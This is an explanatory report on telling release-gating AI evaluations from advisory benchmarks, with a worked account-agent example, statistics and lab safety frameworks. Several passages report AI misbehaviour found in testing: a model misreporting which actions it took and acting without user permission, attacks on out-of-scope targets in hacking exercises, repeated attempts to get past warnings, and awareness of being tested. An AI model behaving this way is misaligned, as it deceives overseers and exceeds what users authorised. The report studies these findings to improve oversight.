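# Which AI evaluations count as governance: release-gating tests and advisory benchmarks

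## What makes an evaluation part of governance

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Developers run evaluations while they train a model, before they release it and after customers start to use it, and outside testers run their own. Some results determine what happens to the system, as when a developer holds a model back because of a bad result. Others appear in a chart in a launch announcement without anyone having to act on them. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which kind they are looking at, because both may use the same questions and scoring.

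Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, define AI governance as the rules, practices and technologies that guide how people develop and deploy AI over its whole lifecycle. Evaluations can fall inside or outside this definition, including benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method that people use to compare systems. Teams can also evaluate systems without benchmarks. In the case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of teams had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials of one version against another.

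A hypothetical company wants to give an AI agent access to its customers' accounts. An agent is a program, built on a language model, that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. It may change an address or issue a refund when the customer has authorised it, but must do nothing beyond that permission. The company will deploy the agent only if tests show unauthorised actions in fewer than 1% of runs. The permission rule is a constraint, something the system must or must not do. The share of runs that break the rule is the violation rate. The 1% is a threshold, the value at which a stated action becomes required.

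To run the test, the company needs a harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and environment in which the model works during the test. Here the harness would include a copy of the account system filled with made-up customers, the agent's real instructions and tools, and a program that logs every action. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) treats the harness as part of the measuring instrument because records altered in one run can change the starting conditions of the next, and may cause a string of failures. The paper also recommends that graders check the state of the environment after the run. For example, they should check the mail server's log to find out whether an agent sent an email, rather than ask the agent. For the account agent, this means comparing the records before and after each run, and also reading the access log, because looking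 at a stranger's account doesn't change its records.

A release gate blocks a system's release until the system has passed stated tests or a named body has decided on the results. Gates can also apply earlier, during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Any gate can mistakenly let through a system that breaks the gate's constraint (a false pass) or block one that meets it (a false stop).

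A governance evaluation is one whose result someone has tied in advance to a decision about the system. An advisory benchmark may inform people, but nobody has to act on its score.

### From a risk to a decision

El Filali and Bedar distinguish risk assessment from evaluation, though people often treat them as the same thing. Risk assessment identifies in advance which harms are possible, how bad and how likely they are, and what the organisation will not accept. Evaluation tests empirically whether a failure happens, how often, under which conditions, and whether a change to the system has made it more or less frequent. El Filali and Bedar link the two in five steps, which the account agent can illustrate.

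| Step | What it settles, after El Filali and Bedar | The account agent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | What could go wrong, how severe and likely it is, what is unacceptable | The agent moves money or reads records without permission |
| Requirement | What must always hold, how to measure it, at which stage, with which threshold | No action beyond the permission on file; violation rate below 1% |
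| Run | Fixed model, prompt and tools; controlled environment; repeated executions; visible traces | Many runs in the copied account system, with every action logged |
| Signal | Pass or fail, failure rate, sensitivity to change, breakdown by stage | Say, 1.4% violations, nearly all of them refunds |
| Decision | Deploy or block, widen or narrow autonomy, send to human review, roll back | The company holds the agent back, or lets it only draft refunds for a person to approve |

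A company that lists "unauthorised refunds" in a risk register needs to test for them to know whether it has the problem. It also needs to decide beforehand what rate it can tolerate, because otherwise a measured rate of 1.4% gives it no reason to act.

The requirement is the hard step. In the example, a 1% tolerance fits poorly with a rule that "must always hold", because an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day could stay just under the threshold and still commit nearly a hundred unauthorised acts. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of work on agent safety, suggests near-zero tolerance when a violation amounts to a breach of permission. The 1% here is illustrative, and a real company might well want a lower threshold.

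El Filali and Bedar argue for their chain but do not report a trial in which organisations that followed it caught more failures than others. The chain is mostly useful as a diagnostic. Readers can ask which risk any published test result came from and which decision it informs, and many results inform no decision.

### Five conditions

No single source sets out the following list. It is a synthesis, and the support for its parts comes from different places.

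1. Someone states the constraint before the test. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, leave organisations free to choose their own thresholds but require them to do so *ex ante*, before the evidence is in. El Filali and Bedar mention a case that shows what happens at the edges. Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, completed a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline policy, so it failed the test as written and yet solved the user's problem. If nobody has fixed the rule first, a team that likes the model can score that run as a success.

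2. A decision depends on the result. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* separates mandatory gates from diagnostic metrics, which engineers use for debugging. For the account agent, the violation rate would be a gate. The average number of steps per refund would be a diagnostic, useful to the engineers and irrelevant to whether the agent goes live.

3. A named person or body has authority to act. Srivastava and Sah divide the work among those who produce evidence, those who verify it, and those who set the thresholds and settle conflicts, on the model of financial audit. El Filali and Bedar likewise argue that engineering teams cannot be the only owners of a test that encodes an organisation's risk limits.

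4. The organisation reruns the test after changes and on a schedule. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) has both parts: a full risk assessment at least once a year, and smaller evaluations that the company may run when it updates a model, after a serious incident, or when the grounds for accepting a risk have shifted. The case for the calendar is that systems can change when nobody has recorded a change. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed one deployed agent and found that its performance moved outside the recorded releases. That is a single deployment, but one is enough to show that a rule of "retest after every update" can miss something.

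5. There is a versioned record that others can check. El Filali and Bedar count the test suite, the thresholds and the grading logic as compliance evidence, which auditors and accident investigators will need. Srivastava and Sah are blunter: "Self-attested evidence is not verifiable evidence." Version numbers follow from the same demand, because a rate of 0.8% means little to a checker who cannot tell which model, prompt and tools produced it.

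The constraint, the decision and the authority make a test part of governance, and reruns and records keep it that way. If a company tested the account agent properly in March but has since changed the agent's instructions and lost the logs, it did hold a governance evaluation in March, but by autumn it no longer has a current one.

### How much force a result has

Even among tests with a place in a release process, some bind much harder than others. It helps to distinguish four degrees of force.

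In the strongest case, a failing result blocks the system automatically. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a testing pipeline for a chat agent in commercial use, with 257 evaluation runs over roughly three months. Its first layer tests the agent on a bank of known questions and checks the results against nine fixed gates, including a safety pass rate of at least 95% and a task success rate above 80%. The pipeline returns one of three verdicts: promote the new version, hold it, or roll back to the old one.

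In a weaker form of governance, the result requires a named body to make a decision. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) presents a gate for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, and it requires a human to review every case that the gate does not promote. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* works this way at company level. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Reaching the threshold triggers this process, but people judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

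A result that serves as one input among several is weaker still. xAI's 2026 framework requires evaluations before public release, but xAI then weighs the results with everything else it knows, including how far it trusts the tests, to reach what it calls "an overall judgment". Other considerations can therefore outweigh a bad score. In the weakest case, the developer only publishes the result.

Summaries can mislead, so finding out which degree applies requires reading the rule itself. Maiorano writes in the introduction that each of the pipeline's three layers produces its own decision to promote, hold or roll back. But in the detailed account, the second layer, which tests longer conversations, has no gates of its own and only informs a manual decision.

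Giving an evaluation more power to block releases is not always better. In simulations, the stricter setting of the AGO gate let through fewer unsafe versions at every sample size tested, but it also produced more false alarms and fewer releases. An automatic block seems right for the account agent's violation rate, which a program can count, but wrong for something like rudeness to customers, where graders will disagree and a false stop is likely.

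In a recent case similar to the invented one, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had regressed against its predecessor in two areas. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), one was deception, as the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken. The other was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model would proceed without asking the user's permission, and at times it turned to outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Jain's account sounds more like people weighing test results than a program enforcing a fixed threshold.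 Either way, the results stopped a launch planned for October. The deception finding also matters for test design, because a grader who relied on such a model's own report of its actions would undercount violations.

### A narrow view and a wide one

So far in this report, an evaluation has counted as governance only if someone tied it to a decision. Others, such as Jiang and colleagues, use the word more broadly. Their governance framework includes benchmarks, even those that no release decision depends on, alongside technical defences and public policy.

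Srivastava and Sah give the most worked-out version of a wide view. They hold that governance covers two sorts of decision: whether a system may operate, and whether it deserves further money. Evidence that the account agent is safe belongs to the first. Evidence that it saves no staff time belongs to the second, and a board could properly close it down on that ground. Their rule for both is to take a decision *D* only when

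Conf(*D* | *E*) > τ(*D*),

where *E* is the evidence, Conf is the confidence that the evidence warrants the decision, and τ is the bar for that decision, higher where an error would do more harm. This τ is not the account agent's 1%. The 1% concerns how the agent behaves; τ concerns how good the evidence about its behaviour has to be. Three clean runs give a violation rate of zero and almost no warrant for putting the agent into service.

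They illustrate the point with two imaginary hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and get the same 94% accuracy. One introduced it through a randomised rollout, logs every case in which a doctor overrides it, and keeps records that an outsider can audit. The other has only the accuracy figure. They argue that only the first hospital can defend its decision to use the model, despite the identical results. This is persuasive, but they don't specify how to calculate the confidence score, so an organisation could satisfy the rule on paper by declaring itself confident.

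The best argument for the wide view is that nobody can set a threshold for a failure they haven't imagined. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring and adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests. Suppose an auditor finds that the account agent has learned to persuade customers to grant it wider permissions. Its violation rate is zero because every action it takes is authorised. The company should plainly act on the finding, and it would be odd to say that the audit played no part in governance.

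The wide view is too broad because it counts any evidence that could support a decision, including every figure a manager has glanced at. It also lets a company under pressure to ship cite the good results and discount the bad ones afterwards. If the company ties a result to a decision in advance, an outsider can see when it has ignored that result.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Srivastava and Sah also insist on thresholds set beforehand. They mainly widen the range of decisions that count, and the narrow view can accept that a test that ends a system's funding below a stated level of benefit is a governance evaluation too. It can also accept unexpected findings. If the company's rule is that any new kind of failure goes to a named committee before release, then the auditor's finding requires a decision. Evidence that nobody has to consider is not yet part of governance,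 even if it is excellent and useful.

### One dataset, two roles

So a test's questions don't determine whether it counts as governance. MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of general and professional knowledge, is far from a safety test and usually appears in rankings and launch charts. El Filali and Bedar describe using it to detect faults. If a model's score suddenly drops 20 points after its developer refreshes the training data, the team can tell that something has broken, and the score itself hardly matters. If the team forbids release after such a drop, it is using MMLU as a release gate.

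Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark's role is a claim about "which decision the score is allowed to support". A compass shows which of two models is better, while a certificate shows that one model is good enough. Koyejo recounts that when Recht and colleagues built fresh test sets for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points but the ranking of the models barely changed. That drop matters little for a compass, which relies on the ranking, but it is a problem for a certificate, which relies on the score itself. The MMLU gate needs only a comparison between two versions of one model. A comparison is not enough for the account agent's gate, because "below 1%" is a claim about a level.

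Sometimes a benchmark has both roles in the same document. MASK is a public benchmark that measures honesty by comparing what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), xAI made a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK a criterion for deployment, and also said it may share its MASK results at major releases. Only the deployment criterion is a governance evaluation, since sharing the results is publicity or, at best, information.

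The first use does not necessarily protect anyone. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the same criterion from xAI's Risk Management Framework and objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. The threshold is also lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass.

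## Telling deciding tests from benchmarks and marketing figures

Developers usually launch a model with an announcement that promotes it and a system card that reports its tests and safeguards. The same score can appear in both, so where it appears doesn't show whether any decision depended on it. Readers can find out by asking four questions about each figure.

1. Which rule does it serve? Look for a published threshold or commitment that covers what the test measures. Many figures in a typical announcement have none.
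2. What result would have changed the decision? If no plausible score could have delayed or restricted the model, the rule has no practical effect.
3. Who would have acted? The answer should be a named body with the power to stop the release, or a program that stops it automatically.
4. Did the developer rerun the test on the version it released? Developers often test checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from partway through training, and later training can change the result.

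Companies keep some of their rules private, so a missing answer doesn't prove that a figure played no part in a decision. But without an answer, outsiders have no grounds for relying on the figure as a safeguard.

### Three figures from the GPT-6 Astra launch

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model has to work out how unfamiliar games behave. OpenAI ties no rule to this score and names nobody who would have acted on a lower one, so by the first three questions it is only a published figure.

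Here the fourth question must also cover the harness. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness. The 99.9% came from a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. OpenAI's table sets that figure beside 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested with the standard harness. The news site TNW explained this difference when it corrected its own coverage in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI disclosed Astra's harness in a footnote, and it knew how much the change mattered because it had written about the same effect in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With the standard harness for both models, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

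OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a finding with much more force, that Astra reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can either find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The framework requires safeguards for such a model even inside the company, so the first question has a clear answer.

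The second is harder because no single score defines the threshold, so people had to weigh several results against each other. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a browser and supervised it without giving it ideas. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some protections. It then took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

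The outcome could have been different, as it was for GPT-6 Sol, a smaller model from the same family. Sol scored 5.5% on a set of recently disclosed flaws, compared with 31.5% for Astra. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judged the evidence sufficient to recommend classifying Sol as below Critical, and Sol received the previous generation's safeguards. The determination therefore has the second-strongest degree of force, in which a result requires a named body to decide.

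Whether a model reaches even a numerical threshold can depend on how the developer counts refusals. In one of the card's biology tests, Astra answered 63.33% of the questions correctly, below the 80% mark that OpenAI uses as an indication of high capability. But Astra had refused many questions, and it may have known some of the answers. When OpenAI counted refusals as successes, the score rose to 90%. This choice errs on the side of caution, but a reader who sees only "63%" and "80%" would wrongly conclude that Astra fell below the mark.

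The third figure is the closest to the account agent. OpenAI placed Astra in realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted unwanted outcomes. Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions was 6.8%, which fell to 4.3% when it had a policy telling it when to ask for the user's approval. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 38.0% without the policy and 7.4% with it.

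OpenAI publishes no maximum for this transaction rate. It introduced "blocking alignment evaluations" before internal use of Astra, but the card doesn't link this test to them. OpenAI also cites its alignment results as a whole when it explains why it was confident enough to deploy. An outsider can therefore assume at most that the transaction rate was one input among several.

The company with the account agent can't judge the model by comparing the 4.3% rate with its own limit, even though the rate is more than four times as high, because OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke errors and the rate on ordinary requests could be far lower. The headline average could mislead the company in the other direction. Astra's rate across all kinds of harm with the approval policy was 3.0%, which is lower than its rate for the kind this company most needs to prevent. The results do show that the model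 sometimes makes unauthorised transactions, so the company has to run its own test.

Readers should also record which version of a document they used. OpenAI revised Astra's health scores on 22 September to correct a misconfigured test. The result on recently disclosed flaws is 31.5% in the card's appendix and 39.0% in the announcement. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version" of the model, so its results only partly answer the fourth question.

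### When a score stands in for a guarantee

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. They started from one well-known critique, followed citations outward, and generally left out papers that introduce or apply a benchmark. The review is therefore a good guide to the ways benchmarks fail, but a poor basis for estimating how often they do.

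Contamination occurs when a model has met a test's questions or answers during training. In one case from the review, Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. The model regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but none published later. Developers seldom help readers check for contamination. In another study that Eriksson and colleagues cite, only 9 of 30 models came with a report on the overlap between training and test data.

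Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, has the same weakness. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one from memory instead. OpenAI acknowledged that contamination may have inflated the score and built a new version from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, on which Astra scored 31.5%. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may also be harder and the scoring may differ. Either way, the 100% score was a poor measure of how well the model could attack software it hadn't seen before.

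Saturation is a simpler problem. Once the best models all score near the maximum, a benchmark can no longer separate them. Koyejo cites a 2026 study that found close to half of widely used benchmarks were saturated for frontier models. OpenAI retired two cybersecurity tests for this reason before it assessed Astra. But saturation does less harm to a release gate than to a ranking. The account agent should finish its test with almost no violations, and the company would be pleased if every candidate passed. It should worry instead that the test is too easy, which it can check by confirming that a deliberately careless agent fails.

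Some benchmark tasks are faulty. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks taken from real software projects, was for a time the standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using it and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI had audited the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of those, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

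OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the successor on 8 July, after less than five months, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents then examined those tasks in detail, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Five software engineers separately reviewed each suspect task, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% could be too low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

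The faults can lower or raise scores. Some tests require details the instructions don't mention, and some instructions are incomplete or misleading, so good solutions fail. Other tests check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, but the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so models must have been passing some of the broken tasks. Weak tests and copied solutions are both likely reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

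The direction of a test's error matters for a release gate. If a developer adds safeguards only once a model is capable enough, a test that rejects correct solutions makes the model look weaker than it is and can let it be released without the safeguards it needs. OpenAI describes tracking this kind of coding ability as an important part of its Preparedness Framework, so the errors could have affected safety decisions as well as launch charts.

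Selective reporting can mislead even when every task is sound. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If the scores of 27 equally good variants differ only through random noise, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above the variants' true level.

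The same trick works on the account agent's gate. Suppose each version of the agent really breaks the permission rule in 2% of cases, and a test consists of 300 runs. A single version has about a 6% chance of scoring below 1% by luck. If the engineers test ten versions and submit the best, the chance that at least one passes is about 46%. A reader who sees only the best result can't detect this, so the company should record every attempt.

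Milder forms of selection are common and often disclosed. In the Astra announcement, OpenAI reports each score as the maximum across the model's effort settings, which may not be the setting a customer uses. It also highlights a test in which Astra never went beyond its authorised target. A less flattering result from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is in the system card, so someone who reads only the announcement will miss it. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. To its credit, OpenAI published the AISI result, along with several benchmarks on which a competitor's model did better.

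According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. Singh and colleagues estimated that access to Chatbot Arena data could improve a model's relative performance on Arena-style questions by up to 112%. Eriksson and colleagues describe teams sharing recipes for high scores and developers tuning models to answer multiple-choice questions. Even without cheating, such practices can raise a score faster than the ability it is meant to measure.

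Release gates are more exposed to this pressure than advisory benchmarks, because a launch depends on them. The account agent's engineers could bring its violation rate to zero by making it refuse every refund. The company can prevent that by also requiring a minimum rate of completed requests. It can also keep some test cases secret, or write new ones after training ends, so that engineers can't train the agent on them.

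OpenAI wrote two of Astra's behavioural tests after training. In one, Astra never tried to get around a refusal from an automated reviewer. In the other, it kept looking for a way past a warning in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Writing tests after training rules out direct training on the questions, though a model may still recognise that it is being tested.

### What a ranking can and cannot support

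People still use benchmarks despite these faults because they cost little to run, allow comparison across companies, and often rank models correctly even when the scores are wrong. The best-known evidence for the last point is the ImageNet retest by Recht and colleagues, in which models scored lower on new images but kept their ranking.

The GPT-6 models show a similar pattern. On ExploitBench, Astra, Sol and Luna scored 100%, 81.7% and 43.4%. Their scores on the recent flaws were much lower, at 31.5%, 5.5% and zero, but the order stayed the same. Three models from one developer are a small sample, however.

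Koyejo treats Recht's result as proof that rankings can survive a retest, but warns against assuming that they always will. The retest only used new, somewhat harder examples of the same task, so it doesn't show that rankings survive contamination, saturation or unequal training. If one company prepares its models for a particular test and a competitor doesn't, their ranking can be wrong too.

Even a perfect ranking can't show that a system meets a constraint. Let *s* be a model's violation rate on a public benchmark and *v* its rate in real use, and suppose that

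*v* = *g*(*s*),

where *g* is some increasing function that nobody knows. If model A has a lower *s* than model B, then A also has a lower *v*, whatever *g* is. But whether A's *v* is below 1% depends entirely on *g*. Say three models score 0.5%, 2% and 5% on the benchmark, and each breaks the rule three times as often with real customers. The benchmark picks out the best model correctly, and that model still fails the company's requirement with a rate of 1.5%.

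Benchmarks are therefore best used to decide what to test next. On OpenAI's internal computer-use safety benchmark, Astra had bad outcomes 2.4% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI designed the test and has an interest in the result, but it used a generic harness to make the comparison fairer. The company choosing a model could reasonably put Astra at the top of its list. It would then run the chosen model in a copy of its own account system, with its own instructions and tools, before letting it deal with customers.

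Koyejo connects this to an older distinction in the study of evaluation between formative evaluation, which helps a team improve something while building it, and summative evaluation, which judges whether the finished thing is good enough. A misleading formative score usually wastes the team's own time, but when a summative test wrongly passes a system, the people harmed are usually users, who had no say in the measurement. Regulators have a particularly hard task because they often can't run a private trial first, as a product team can, and companies will optimise against whatever threshold regulators set.

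Researchers and policymakers keep disagreeing about benchmarks because they use the scores for different purposes, so both can be right. In interviews that Koyejo cites, Hardy and colleagues found that practitioners in all settings used benchmarks to compare models. Academics were mostly content with them as a measure of progress, but those in product and policy roles often found them inadequate for substantive decisions.

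### Borrowing the authority of standards

A company can also describe its own test in a way that makes it look like a guarantee. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that companies and governments talk about AI evaluations as though they were technical standards, and that this gives the companies' expertise an authority it hasn't earned. They use the definition of a standard from NIST, the US standards agency: an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts in the subject and typically approved by a recognised professional body. A developer may create its own test without agreeing the method with anyone else or involving experts in the subject it says the test covers.

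Abdu and Jacobs are concerned about who makes decisions. They argue that authority moves from regulation to evaluations, and from specialists in areas such as consumer protection, civil rights and privacy to specialists in AI. One of their examples is a safety leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, where users can tick boxes for "Ethics" and "Fairness" as if there were an agreed way to measure them. Another is the US government's decision in June 2025 to turn its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose work centres on evaluations.

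These examples show how people present evaluations, but they don't establish that any regulator has dropped or weakened a rule because of the comparison. Still, the problem could arise with the account agent. Suppose the model's developer advertises a 99% "account safety" score. To produce that score, the developer had to decide whether a customer who says "sort out my bill" has authorised a refund. That is a question about consumer law and the company's promises, and the score doesn't show how the developer answered it.

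The natural reply is that developers have access and expertise nobody else can match, and the Astra card supports this. OpenAI's own testers could read the model's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies while they looked for ways around its protections. One part of that work used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Apollo Research had only three days. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the testing period was short and the model often remarked on being tested. If outsiders had to do all the testing, much of it would be worse.

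But developers decide how much of this access to share. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, a version of Astra without the usual refusals so that it could measure the model's capabilities. Developers' expertise also has limits, and OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts when it set preliminary thresholds for its new biology tests. Access and expertise are good reasons for developers to run tests, but much weaker reasons to let them decide alone what counts as a pass. The account agent's supplier may well be best placed to build the harness, but the company that answers to the customers should define what those customers have authorised and set the limit on violations.

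## Writing the rule that a test enforces

The company with the account agent wants unauthorised actions in fewer than 1% of runs. Two engineers could agree on that aim and still disagree about whether to count a run in which the agent opened the wrong customer's record but changed nothing. If the agent broke the rule in 2 runs out of 300, they could also disagree about whether it passed or whether 300 runs were too few to tell. The company can avoid these arguments if, before anyone sees a result, it writes down which actions count as unauthorised and how many runs the test needs.

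### From a feared harm to a named person

The company fears that customers will lose money or privacy because the agent did something they hadn't allowed. It can't measure those losses before release, so it needs an indicator, a quantity it can measure in a test that rises and falls with the harm. The share of runs with at least one unauthorised action is convenient because each run gives a yes or no. But it is crude because it counts viewing a stranger's address the same as issuing a £5,000 refund, so the company might add a stricter rule for large payments.

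The threshold should depend on how much harm the company will accept. If the agent handles 10,000 requests a day and an unauthorised action costs £40 on average to put right, a 1% rate of unauthorised actions would cost £4,000 a day, or nearly £1.5 million a year. If the board wouldn't accept that cost, the threshold should be lower than 1%.

Finally, someone has to act on the result. The head of the team that built the agent will usually want to ship it, so the company gives the job to its chief risk officer. The full rule might read:

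> The company will release a version of the account agent only if the 95% upper confidence bound on its unauthorised-action rate is below 1%. An unauthorised action is any viewing, change or payment that the customer's permission on file does not cover. The rate is the share of runs that include at least one unauthorised action. Engineers must test the version they intend to release and report every attempt. If the bound is 1% or higher, the chief risk officer must hold the version back or limit it to drafting refunds for a person to approve. Nobody may change this rule for a version once its test has begun.

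The upper confidence bound is a cautious estimate of the true rate, which a test can only sample. If *k* of *n* independent runs break the rule, the 95% bound is the rate *u* at which a result this good or better would turn up only 5% of the time:

P(at most *k* violations in *n* runs, if the true rate is *u*) = 0.05.

With no violations in 300 runs, this becomes (1 − *u*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05. The bound is about 0.99%, so the agent narrowly passes. With two violations, the observed rate is only 0.67%, but the bound is about 2.1%, so the agent fails.

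The bound makes a lucky pass much less likely. An agent with a true violation rate of 2% had about a 6% chance of scoring below 1% by luck. It would now have to complete all 300 runs without a violation, and the chance of that is about 0.2%. But the bound also fails more agents that should pass. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% would fail a 300-run test about 78% of the time, so the company would want a larger sample.

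### Three kinds of rule

The account agent's rule limits how often a system misbehaves. Developers of the most capable models also write rules about what a model is able to do and how well their protections work.

| Kind of rule | What the test must establish | A version for the account agent | The dangerous mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trigger | Whether the system can do something dangerous, in which case safeguards become due | If the agent can edit its own permissions, it gets no live access until engineers have locked them | The test makes the system look weaker than it is |
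| Safeguard sufficiency | Whether the protections reduce the remaining risk to an accepted level | The approval step must stop at least 99 of 100 bad refunds that testers plant | Testers overlook a way round the protection |
| Behaviour limit | How often the system breaks a constraint | The upper bound on unauthorised actions must be below 1% | The test cases are easier than real requests |

A capability trigger needs testers who try hard to make the model succeed. OpenAI says in its Preparedness Framework that it tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available harness. Even then, the company treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model could do, because people keep finding better ways to use models after release.

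To decide whether its safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI lists the ways a severe harm could occur and matches each with safeguards. It then chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and sets an efficacy threshold. For example, if the company relies on monitoring to catch malicious users, it might have testers attack the monitor and record how much the monitor misses, or measure how long staff take to fix a newly discovered weakness.

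The weak point is the overall standard that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers the 2025 version better than its predecessor but objects that its safeguards sections don't state a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection seems right about the published text. OpenAI promises a threshold for each safeguard but doesn't publish general values, so an outsider can't tell how much remaining risk would be too much.

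A behaviour limit, such as xAI's 50% ceiling on dishonesty in the MASK benchmark, is easier to check. But such limits suit harms that an organisation can tolerate individually. If a model gave real help with a biological weapon in 1% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting that help at least once. For harms that severe, developers rely mainly on capability triggers and on showing that their safeguards are sufficient.

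### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic commit to

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules linking test results to safeguards and release decisions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the three companies' frameworks and finds that their thresholds differ in scope, precision and even which risks they cover. It also cites a 2025 count of clauses in twelve published policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Nine policies had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and all twelve had some accountability mechanism. METR counted whether a policy contained each kind of clause, so a vague clause counted the same as a strict one.

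OpenAI's framework, last revised in April 2025, has the most detail on who does what. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, it confirmed that the framework remains the foundation of its approach. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

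Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for example by helping someone with only basic technical training create a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if it opens a new kind of route, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. A High model needs security controls during development and safeguards before deployment. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

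The April 2025 text goes further for Critical models, requiring OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026. To check whether OpenAI followed its own rule, an outsider would need to see the Critical standard and the date the company adopted it.

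Before deployment, OpenAI staff run automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that may signal High or Critical capability. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for deeper investigation. A separate report covers the safeguards, and the group recommends deployment, more testing or stronger protections.

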